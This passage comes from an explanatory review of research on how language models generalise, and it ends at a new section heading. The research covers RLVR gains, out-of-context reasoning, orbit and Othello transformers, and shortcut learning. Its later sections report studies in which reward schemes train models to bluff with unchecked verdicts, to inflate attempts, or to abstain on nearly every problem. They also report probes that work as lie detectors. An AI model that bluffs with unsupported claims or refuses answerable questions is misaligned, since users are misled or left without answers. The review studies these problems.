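The gain in mathematics, by contrast, came mostly from better reasoning. Yin and colleagues used another model to sort the wrong answers on MATH500 into format errors and reasoning errors. The base model made format errors on 1.8% of the problems and reasoning errors on 26.6%. After RLVR on mathematics, these rates fell to 0.6% and 19.6%. Yet the subject of the training prompts hardly mattered. Only 4.4% of the Chat prompts concern mathematics or statistics, but the model trained on them scored within a point of the one trained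 on mathematics alone.

This would make sense if the base model could already do most of the mathematics and training made it more consistent. Results on AIME, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek used, fit this explanation. On 90 problems from three years of the competition, the base model solved 7.7% at the first attempt and the mathematics-trained model 14.3%. When Yin and colleagues allowed 32 attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the figures rose to 33.3% and 38.9%. On the 30 problems from 2026, the base model solved two more than the trained model when each had 32 attempts.

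The GPQA column is the most relevant to the metallurgist's question and the hardest to interpret. The model trained by RLVR on mathematics scored 47.5% after five passes, 45.0% after ten and 43.4% after 15. With 198 questions, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and two runs of another set-up that differed only in their random seed finished 4.0 points apart. The model trained by RLVR on Web prompts fell from 53.5% after five passes to 38.9% after 15, even though its prompts included physics problems. These results are too noisy to show whether RLVR on mathematics makes science answers a few points better or worse, but they make a gain in science as large as the one on HumanEval unlikely.

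### When a score is worse than guessing

Fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions appears to seriously reduce a model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.1% after this training. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 10,000 worked solutions, its score fell from 38.9% to 15.2%, and the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 22.2% to 4.6%.

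GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Forgetting science can't by itself push a model far below that. Either the model systematically prefers wrong options, which would be strange, or many of its responses contain no answer that the scoring program can read. If the readable answers were right at least as often as random guesses, a score of 10.1% means that at most about 40% of the responses were readable, and a score of 4.6% means that at most about 18% were.

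Two other results support this. In the earlier version, fine-tuning on mathematics solutions also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics itself, from 73.6% to 67.4% on MATH500. And Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, scored 10.1% on GPQA before Yin and colleagues trained it. RLVR on mathematics then raised its score to 19.2%, still below the score expected from guessing. Worked solutions also tend to be long, and a model that imitates them may run out of space before it reaches an answer. Yin and colleagues didn't count unreadable responses on GPQA as they did on MATH500, so it is unknown how much of the fall is due to format. The low scores are good evidence that the training made the models less usable on science questions, at least with that scoring program, but poor evidence that the models lost scientific knowledge.

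*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examines the same question in more than 20 open reasoning models that other developers had already trained, all strong on recent mathematics benchmarks. Its "Transferability Index" measures how far a model's gains carry over to other tasks. These include science questions, coding, planning and logical deduction, as well as conversation and following instructions, which need less reasoning. The gains carried over in some models but not in others, so success in mathematics doesn't by itself predict success elsewhere. The variety of models makes this finding more general than one from a single base model. The experiments by Yin and colleagues complement it by holding the base model fixed.

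### A city identified from its distances

Benchmark scores don't show what a model has learned about the subject behind its training examples. Two experiments examined this by training a model to predict numbers and then asking about what produced them, with opposite results.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues report the more encouraging result in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned OpenAI's general language model GPT-3.5 on short documents that each gave the distance between a known city and "City 50337", a code name for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from Paris. No single document identified Paris, but together they did, because two distances leave two possible points on the globe and a third usually decides between them.

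The model then answered questions of a kind absent from the fine-tuning data, such as which country City 50337 is in and what people there commonly eat. The prompts included none of the distances, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model has to combine many training examples, and out of context because those examples appear only in training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this with a later finding that models can describe the behaviour their fine-tuning examples display.

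Four other tasks gave similar results. A model trained only on individual coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased. A model trained on pairs of numbers (x, f(x)) could define f in Python and compute its inverse, for simple functions such as x + 14 and 3x + 2. Fine-tuning worked better than putting the same documents in the prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them.

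They also warn that the ability is unreliable. The models never learned some of the functions, and they predicted new numbers of the familiar kind much more reliably than they answered questions about where the numbers came from. After a reader raised the question in an online discussion of the paper, a follow-up check found a correlation of only about 0.16, across models and functions, between how well a model defined a function and how well it predicted the function's values outside the training range. So a model's ability to state a rule was weak evidence that it could apply the rule correctly, and vice versa.

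### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next positions of orbiting planets. The model had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated sequences, each giving the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions account for) above 0.9999.

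Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, using ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. The force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at a distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned anything like this. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces as examples. A model that already represented gravity should need few examples, but its predictions were poor.

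Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five didn't contain the distance. As a control, they trained another model directly on the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered the correct law from that model in every sample.

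The strange formulas show that the transformer's errors followed no consistent rule from one sample to the next. They shouldn't be taken as laws that the transformer computes, because a search for formulas will return something odd when the predictions are erratic. The control model also had an advantage, since it received the masses as input, while the transformer would have had to infer them. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but positions reveal very little about that mass, because a light planet follows almost the same path around a sun as one twice as heavy. This may account for part of the gap, but the missing dependence on distance is harder to explain, since distance can be calculated from the positions.

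Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello, where the causes are easier to examine. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next move, using 20 million games written as lists of moves. The networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time. Always playing legally requires knowing the position on the board, so one might infer that the networks had learned to track it.

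To test whether the networks rely on board positions, the researchers assigned a random 0 or 1 to each position and fine-tuned the networks on a small number of games labelled this way. A network that relies on positions should give the same label to any two games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Othello-trained transformer scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike, while a transformer with no training on Othello scored 0.708. For treating different boards differently, the Othello-trained transformer scored 0.624, compared with 0.843 without that training. Othello training did improve the score on identical boards for some other types of network, such as Mamba, which rose from 0.303 to 0.682.

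A further test suggests that the networks instead learned a rough version of the board that is good enough to predict legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the legal next moves on the reconstructed board were still right. The networks had been trained to predict moves, and a rough board that gives the right moves works as well for that as the true board. It is less useful for other questions, such as which player has more pieces along the edge.

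### Why one succeeded and the other failed

The most important difference is probably the models' earlier training. GPT-3.5 had been trained on a lot of text about Paris before it was fine-tuned on distances to City 50337. A commenter in the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots* argued that fine-tuning only had to link the new name to a concept already in the model. Once that link exists, the model can answer questions about food and countries as it could before. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained had only been given coordinates, so it had no existing concept of force and would have had to learn one from them.

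Treutlein and colleagues designed one of their tasks partly to see whether a name was necessary. The data came from a mixture of two functions, and the prompt didn't name them or mention that there were two. The model did poorly, but it picked out the right functions more often than chance. This result is consistent with the commenter's explanation, because training might link a familiar concept to a form of prompt as easily as to a name. Linking can also be difficult in practice, which would explain why the models learned to predict the numbers more reliably than they learned to describe their source.

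In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) repeated the planetary experiment in a simpler form to find out why the model had not learned gravity. One problem was how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the model started with an unrelated representation for each bin, so it had to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together in space. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from the model's representation had an R² of about 0.86. A model that represents positions this inaccurately can't accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

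They therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some random noise added during training to stop small errors from building up. This improved the predictions, but the model still didn't come to represent force precisely. What made the difference was how many past positions it could use:

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
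| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The numbers measure how accurately a weighted sum of the network's internal values reproduces each quantity. Given 100 positions, the model seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. Given two positions, it can't fit an ellipse, and it instead represents the force, which it can use to work out the next step.

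The model with 100 positions also made the better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Accurate prediction therefore may not lead a model to the underlying mechanism. A developer choosing between the two models by prediction error would pick the one that fits ellipses, although an ellipse is the wrong curve for a comet that passes close to Jupiter. Liu and colleagues produced the Newtonian model by limiting it to two positions, because they knew that Newton's equations need only two. For an unsolved problem, nobody would know the right number.

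Liu and colleagues believe that the model that represents force would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation and don't test it. Their evidence is also limited because, as Vafa and colleagues had pointed out about this type of analysis, finding a quantity inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Fine-tuning the two-position model to predict forces in new solar systems would be a more direct test.

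The standards for success also differed between the two original experiments. Treutlein and colleagues counted a model as successful if it beat a baseline, so getting City 50337 right somewhat more often than the baseline would be enough. Vafa and colleagues looked for the exact law, so a model whose forces were roughly right might still fail.

If a language model learns from measurements of an unnamed metal that the metal is nickel, it might answer other questions about the metal correctly, because the base model knows a lot about nickel. But if the measurements depend on a mechanism that nobody has described, the city experiment gives no reason to expect the model to find it. The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict measurements very well without finding the mechanism behind them.

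### Changes of wording

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that an unfamiliar grammatical pattern can cause problems for a model even when the question doesn't involve a new mechanism. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 simple facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a city is in or the genre of a creative work. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on facts written in their usual pattern and in a pattern from a different kind of fact.

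For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the share of correct answers was as follows:

| Prompt | Usual pattern | Pattern from another domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same words as in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The antonym row shows most clearly that the model relied on the pattern and the name in the question more than on its meaning. Replacing key words with their opposites changes or destroys the meaning of the question, but the model gave the answer to the original question about as often as before. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters behaved similarly. On prompts with the training words, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 for the smaller model and from 0.92 to 0.51 for the larger, so there is no sign that size helped within this range.

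Part of the drop comes from the experiment's design. Shaib and colleagues wrote every prompt as a vague statement that one thing is associated with another, so that the wording wouldn't give away the domain. This made the grammatical pattern the main clue to which association the prompt was about. A person given the name Paris in the pattern used for genres might reasonably hesitate to answer "France." The experiment shows that a model will learn such a shortcut when the training data contain one, but it can't show how often ordinary training data do.

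Shaib and colleagues also tested models they hadn't trained on these artificial facts, using instructions from a public fine-tuning collection. In judging the sentiment of short messages, with synonyms in the instruction, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the pattern came from another domain. Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, had mixed results. It scored 0.33 with both patterns on the same test, and fell only from 0.84 to 0.81 on a test of logical relations between sentences. Its sentiment score fell from 0.67 to 0.22 with antonyms but rose from 0.50 to 0.67 with paraphrases. Shaib and colleagues count it among the models that show the effect, though these results are weaker evidence than those for OLMo-2.

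### From small models to large ones

The planetary transformer had roughly a ten-thousandth as many parameters as the largest models of its time and was not trained on any text. One can reasonably object that its failure is weak evidence about a frontier model trained on physics textbooks. The explanation above partly supports this objection, since a model that already has the concept of gravity only needs to connect the data to it. GPT-4 also outperformed GPT-3.5 on the out-of-context tasks, as one would expect if larger models make such connections more easily.

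Larger models also fail under small changes. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested widely used models on a family puzzle: if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. Changing the numbers of brothers and sisters doesn't change the reasoning, so a model that understands the puzzle should do about equally well on every version.

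In 60 trials of each version of the puzzle, GPT-4 was right almost every time on one and almost never on another. Telling it to think carefully made no real difference. Nezhurina and colleagues checked that models could handle the steps by asking easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. The models' accuracy on these questions did not vary so widely between versions. On the original puzzle, conventional language models often gave a confident and plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

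DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and o3-mini, which were trained to reason at length, had higher average scores, but their accuracy still varied strongly between versions of the same problem. In these tests, chain-of-thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, reduced models' sensitivity to the particular numbers in a problem but did not eliminate it.

All of these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may well solve the puzzle every time. But a high score on a well-known puzzle could come from better reasoning or from practice on that puzzle, and only new puzzles can distinguish the two. Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the puzzle, and its performance rose from zero to strong across the versions. They also suspect that published versions are in the training data of other models.

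Experiments on small models can identify causes, and tests on large models can confirm that similar failures occur there, but neither shows that the causes are the same. To find out, a developer would have to train a frontier model more than once, changing one factor between runs, or at least repeat the last stage of training this way. Outsiders can't do this for models whose weights and training data are private. The evidence from small models is best used to decide which failures to look for in a large one, but it's a poor guide to how often they will occur.

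### Does success on one unfamiliar test predict success on another?

The metallurgist can't test a model on every kind of question in advance, so it would help if a good result on one OOD test meant the model would probably do well on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines this with two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, in sizes up to about 30 billion parameters. The experimenters fine-tuned the models on datasets such as SNLI and MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and then measured their accuracy on several test sets from other sources.

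Fine-tuned models often did well on a range of these tests, though not all. OPT with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MNLI, beat the other models on most of the test sets. The paper warns against treating this apparent consistency as evidence that generalisation results are robust. Larger models tend to do better on everything, so comparing models of different sizes will make any two tests appear to agree.

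To remove the effect of model size, the paper follows single models through their fine-tuning. Accuracy on some of the OOD tests rose and fell together, most clearly for the largest OPT model fine-tuned on SNLI. But accuracy on questions from the training distribution also moved with them to some extent, so two OOD tests might agree only because both depend on how well the model has learned the original task. In that case, the second OOD test would add little to the results of a test on the training distribution.

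Partial correlation is a standard way to separate these possibilities. Let r_AB be the correlation between accuracy on OOD tests A and B, and let r_AI and r_BI be the correlation of each with accuracy on in-distribution questions. The correlation that remains after allowing for in-distribution accuracy is

(r_AB − r_AI r_BI) / √((1 − r_AI²)(1 − r_BI²))

Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.80, and each has a correlation of 0.90 with in-distribution accuracy. The numerator is then 0.80 − 0.81, and the partial correlation is about −0.05. Among checkpoints with the same in-distribution accuracy, doing well on A would be almost no help in predicting performance on B. If A and B each had a correlation of 0.50 with in-distribution accuracy instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.73, and a good result on A would be real evidence of a good result on B.

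Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can also depend on when training stops. During fine-tuning, OPT's accuracy on the OOD tests swung widely and mostly unpredictably, while OLMo2's was steady. A single OOD score for a model like OPT therefore partly reflects which checkpoint the developer saved, and the same model might have scored quite differently a little earlier or later in its training.

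## Controlled experiments: what narrow training does to honesty and to unrelated claims

Narrow training can change how a model uses the knowledge it already has. It may stop the model from responding that it can't answer a question, or change its claims about subjects the training didn't cover. Researchers have studied both effects by training open models and comparing them with the originals.

### Problems that have no answer

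*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) started with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to make some of them unanswerable. o3-mini could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never introduced, or delete the question itself. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 are written on a blackboard, one is erased, and the solver has to identify it from the average of the rest. The altered version doesn't give the starting number, so many answers fit. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

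Two of the researchers checked 300 of these rewritten problems and judged about 87% correctly made, so perhaps one in eight was flawed, for example because it still had an answer. They used only checked problems for the test set.

They then trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, by RLVR on the original problems. Every prompt instructed the model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The refusal rate on unanswerable questions fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. On one set of word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. Right-or-wrong grading encouraged guessing during training because the original problems all have answers, so a refusal never earned a reward, while a guess sometimes did.

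As a remedy, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing to answer them. The table compares models after standard training and after this modified training. The word problems and the factual questions have no answer, so a higher refusal rate is better. MATH-500 is the set of ordinary mathematics problems that Yin and colleagues also used.

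| Model | Refusals, word problems | Refusals, factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

After the remedy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused more of the word problems than the 30% it had refused before any of this training. The remedy hardly worked on the smallest model, which learned to refuse reliably only when at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy usually fell by a few percentage points. The largest drops, of up to 10 points, were on a contest with only 40 problems, and the biggest was in the model that had barely learned to refuse, so some of that drop is probably noise.

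The results on factual questions are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues take them as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because the training included only mathematics. But the factual questions in the test were all unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on them. The only answerable questions were in mathematics. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that recognises unanswerable factual questions from one that has become reluctant to answer factual questions in general.

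It also tests a special kind of ignorance, where nobody could answer the problem because a fact is missing, and careful reading can reveal this. The metallurgist's alloy question does have an answer, though the model may not be able to work it out. Practice at noticing missing facts might help a model admit that it can't, but Song and colleagues didn't test this.

### Counting the questions a model attempts

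If a model stops refusing to answer, its score can rise without any improvement in its knowledge. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call this attempt inflation. They accept that RLVR works on tasks a program can check, but argue that many reported gains are partly artefacts of how researchers measured them.

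To separate attempts from knowledge, they compare models on "shared" questions, which every model in the comparison attempted. Their test uses factual questions, and the number of questions differs between the three groups in this table:

| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
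| Trained by RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Trained by RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the reasoning models attempted many more questions than the ordinary models, but they were no more accurate on the questions both attempted, and their calibration was worse. Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of the extra attempts, because fine-tuning on written-out reasoning increased them nearly as much. Calibration doesn't always get worse, since DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. However, the two models differ in several stages of training, and R1's ECE still means an average gap of about 32 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A user can expect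 a reasoning model to decline fewer questions than an ordinary one, but can't infer from these results that it is worse calibrated.

Tu and colleagues also found that some researchers give the trained model many attempts at each problem and the base model only a few, so part of the gain comes from the extra attempts. When the team reran published models under one set of conditions, Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, compared with a published 46.7%. Three other models scored about 5 to 8 points below their published results on the same test. Some models changed little, and a few scored higher on some tests than their developers had reported. The random seed and sampling settings alone can change an AIME score by three to five points.

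Another problem is contamination, where the test questions were already in a model's training data. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem and had them complete the rest and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right final answer to 58% of the truncated MATH-500 problems but to none from AIME 2025, which was newer. A Llama model answered 2.8% of the MATH-500 problems correctly and none of the AIME ones. AIME problems are harder, which could explain some of the gap between the tests, but it's hard to see how a model could answer so many incomplete questions without having memorized many of them. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 58.2% on the same MATH-500 test. Yin and colleagues trained a smaller model from this family, so its MATH500 scores may also partly reflect memorization.

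Tu and colleagues propose that anyone reporting a gain from RLVR give both models the same number of attempts, use at least three random seeds, and publish refusal rates, accuracy on shared questions and calibration. They also ask for at least one test set that shows no sign of contamination.

None of these measures shows whether a person could notice the remaining errors. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined this in models that answer questions about images. Volunteers had 20 seconds to spot each false claim about an image, and the researchers sorted the claims by how often people caught them. Reinforcement learning on correct answers reduced one 3-billion-parameter model's error rate from 50% to 23% on questions about easily spotted errors, but only from 72% to 56% on questions about errors that people often missed. Training with a larger penalty for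 hard-to-spot errors lowered the rate on those questions to 46%. If something similar happens with technical claims, the metallurgist will find fewer mistakes in a better-trained model partly because the remaining ones are harder to spot.

### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive conditions under which a reward trains a model to make claims it can't support. They consider tasks in which a program can confirm one verdict but not the opposite one. For example, a model reads a Python function and labels it "correct" or "buggy". If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can check this by running the function on that input. No set of tests can confirm "correct", because the function might still fail on some other input.

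The alloy question has the same structure. Finding one phase with a lower free energy proves that an alloy is unstable, but comparing it with a list of known phases doesn't prove that it is stable, because the list may be incomplete.

Suppose a model gets a reward of b whenever it says "correct", without any check of that answer. When it says "buggy", it gets r if its counterexample works and nothing if it fails. On a buggy function, saying "correct" is a bluff, which always gets b. Giving a counterexample is an attempt, which gets pr on average if the model's counterexamples work at a rate p.

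Bottman and Oblomkov use DeepSeek's training method without the division by the standard deviation, so a response's score is its reward minus the group average. If k of the n responses to a question are bluffs and n − k are attempts, the expected average reward is

[kb + (n − k)pr] / n

Subtracting this from b and from pr gives the expected scores:

bluff: ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

attempt: (k/n) × (pr − b)

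In every group that contains both, training favours attempts if pr is greater than b and bluffs if it is smaller. The predicted condition for honesty to survive is therefore

pr/b > 1

One of their models starts with p = 0.66, so training favors attempts over bluffs only if r exceeds b/0.66, or about 1.5b. If a bluff gets a reward of 1 and a valid attempt gets 1.39, an attempt gets 0.92 on average. In a group of eight with four bluffs and four attempts, the average reward is 0.96, so a bluff is 0.04 above average and an attempt is 0.04 below. The difference is small, but it favors bluffs in every mixed group, so each training step makes them slightly more common.

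Most of the experiments use logic puzzles, because a program can generate and check as many as needed. Each puzzle gives some facts and if-then rules and asks whether they imply a goal. The bluff is to say, without a valid proof, that the goal follows. The attempt is to say that it doesn't and list everything that does follow. Bottman and Oblomkov call a run collapsed if, at the end, the model gives the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where the bluff is wrong, and say it survives if the model does so on at least 60%.

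They tested the threshold in seven conditions: four logic-puzzle set-ups, two models that judge code, and one model allowed to abstain on school mathematics problems. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 didn't collapse either, which the simple calculation doesn't predict.

The abstention experiment is relevant to the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. Adding λ to every score doesn't change which response is better, and it gives the scheme above with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The condition pr/b > 1 becomes λ < p/(1 − p). Unlike in the scheme above, "I don't know" gets the guaranteed score, and collapse means abstaining on nearly everything.

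The model was right on 70% of the problems, so once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 2.3 times the reward for a right one, abstaining on every problem scores better than answering every problem. With a penalty of about 3, one run kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems in both runs. The best policy at that penalty is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 90%, which is presumably the case on many of the easier problems. So a scoring rule can reward honest abstention in principle and still lead a small model to abstain on almost every problem.

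### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The simple threshold is based only on the buggy functions. The training set also contains correct functions, and rewarding the verdict "correct" on those makes the model more likely to label buggy functions "correct" too. Bottman and Oblomkov add a correction term, κ, to account for this.

Let h be the probability that the model calls a given function buggy. A function affects the verdict only if its group of responses contains both verdicts, so its influence is proportional to h(1 − h). This is largest when the model is evenly split and zero when every response agrees. Write W_t for the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy functions and W_o for the sum over the correct ones. The buggy functions push the model towards saying "buggy" with a strength of

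W_t(p̃r − b)

where p̃ is the success rate of the counterexamples, weighted by h(1 − h). On the correct functions, "buggy" earns c less than "correct", which creates an opposite push of W_o c. A share s of this carries over to the buggy functions. The model becomes more honest about buggy functions if the first push is larger than the part that carries over:

W_t(p̃r − b) > s W_o c

Dividing both sides by W_t b gives

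p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s W_o c / (W_t b)

In the code experiments, c equals b because on a correct function one verdict earns b and the other earns nothing. If the model is equally undecided about both kinds of function and s is near 1, then κ is near 1 and the ratio must start at about 2 instead of 1. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated s from the model's gradients (the directions in which each example would change the network) and obtained a starting threshold for pr/b of about 2.1 for both code models.

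As training continues, the model becomes consistent about the correct functions, so their h(1 − h) falls towards zero. κ falls with it, and the threshold returns to about 1. A run with a ratio between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore first become less honest and then recover. In logic runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98%.

The drop was much greater in the code experiments. At a ratio of 1.25, one model identified only 26% of the buggy functions after ten steps of training. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct functions from the training set, it identified 92% at the same point, as the theory predicts. But by step 30 this model called every correct function buggy, because nothing in its training rewarded it for doing otherwise.

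### A checker and a lottery

To find out why some runs below the threshold survive, Bottman and Oblomkov compared two rewards that have the same average value at the start of training. One uses the checker. The other is a lottery that gives each attempt a reward of r with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The lottery is as likely to reward an invalid attempt as a valid one, so it doesn't train the model to produce more valid ones.

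With pr/b = 0.95 on the easier logic puzzles, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four runs with the lottery collapsed. Under the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b from 0.95 to about 1.07, above the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which the model's attempts must improve enough before bluffs replace them altogether. If the model stops making attempts first, there are none for the checker to reward.

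In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked runs survived, while every lottery run collapsed. For harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov used their model of the race to predict in advance that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, but they ended with honesty between 20% and 47%, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs. Three failures are weak evidence for such low probabilities, though the large difference in honesty between the two rewards is harder to attribute to chance.

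### Paying too much for finding bugs

Too large a reward for finding bugs makes the model report bugs that aren't there, although the simple threshold suggests that a larger reward is always safer. A share s′ of the push towards "buggy" carries over to correct functions. Once s′W_t(p̃r − b) exceeds W_o c, the model becomes more likely to call correct functions buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this would happen at a ratio of about 2.2 for both code models.

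They trained each model once at a ratio of 2 and once at 3. The table shows the share of correct functions that the models called correct, before training and after 100 steps:

| Model | Before | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models identified 93% and 87% of the buggy functions, but they now also reported bugs in about half of the working ones. A developer who measured only the first result would think the training had gone well. In these experiments, the ratio also had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start, which left almost no room below the ceiling of about 2.2.

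### Starting generously

Because the threshold changes, a developer may be able to train a model under a reward that would otherwise cause it to bluff. The developer first trains the model with the checker at a ratio above 1. The model's attempts improve, and it becomes consistent about items where the unchecked verdict is right. Once its success rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1 at the intended reward, the developer reduces r.

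On the harder logic puzzles, the first stage raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, which raises the ratio from 0.92 to 1.07 at r = 1.39b. In three runs that began with the improved model, honesty never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. In the three runs that used the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and then recovered to at most 47%.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this schedule from only one generously trained model for each level of puzzle difficulty. All their models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and every code result comes from a single run. They estimate each threshold from a ratio at which runs collapse and a higher one at which runs survive, and they tested most of these ratios with only one run. The tasks are also artificial. In the logic task, the researchers could have rewarded only proofs and complete lists, but they chose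 to reward unsupported claims to imitate tasks where one verdict can't be checked. They also show that dividing by the standard deviation, as the usual method does, moves the threshold, to about r = b for one of their models. The numerical thresholds therefore shouldn't be applied to a large commercial model. But the mechanism needs only a scoring rule that rewards unchecked claims more reliably than checked ones, and developers of any model could create one by accident.

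### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that always says "correct" might have lost the ability to find bugs or might only have stopped reporting them. Bottman and Oblomkov examined ten collapsed models trained on the easier logic puzzles. Before the reinforcement learning, they had fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values that indicates whether the goal follows from the rules. They applied this probe unchanged to the collapsed models.

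The probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, although the models now gave nearly the same verdict on all of them. But training had shifted the probe's scores, so its original cutoff misclassified between 55% and 98% of the puzzles whose goal didn't follow. An auditor using such a probe as a lie detector would have to set a new cutoff after training, which requires some items with known answers.

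Ordinary models show a milder form of this. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly ten models leaned towards answering just before they produced the first word of a response. It compared the score of the most likely word to begin an answer with that of the most likely word to begin an admission of ignorance. The difference distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small classifier that used selected parts of the network made the right choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often. So on such questions, some of a model's apparent ignorance of its own limits comes from a badly placed threshold for answering. Both experiments used questions whose answerability or truth the researchers knew, and an internal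 signal may be less reliable on a subject the model has barely learned.

### From insecure code to unrelated answers

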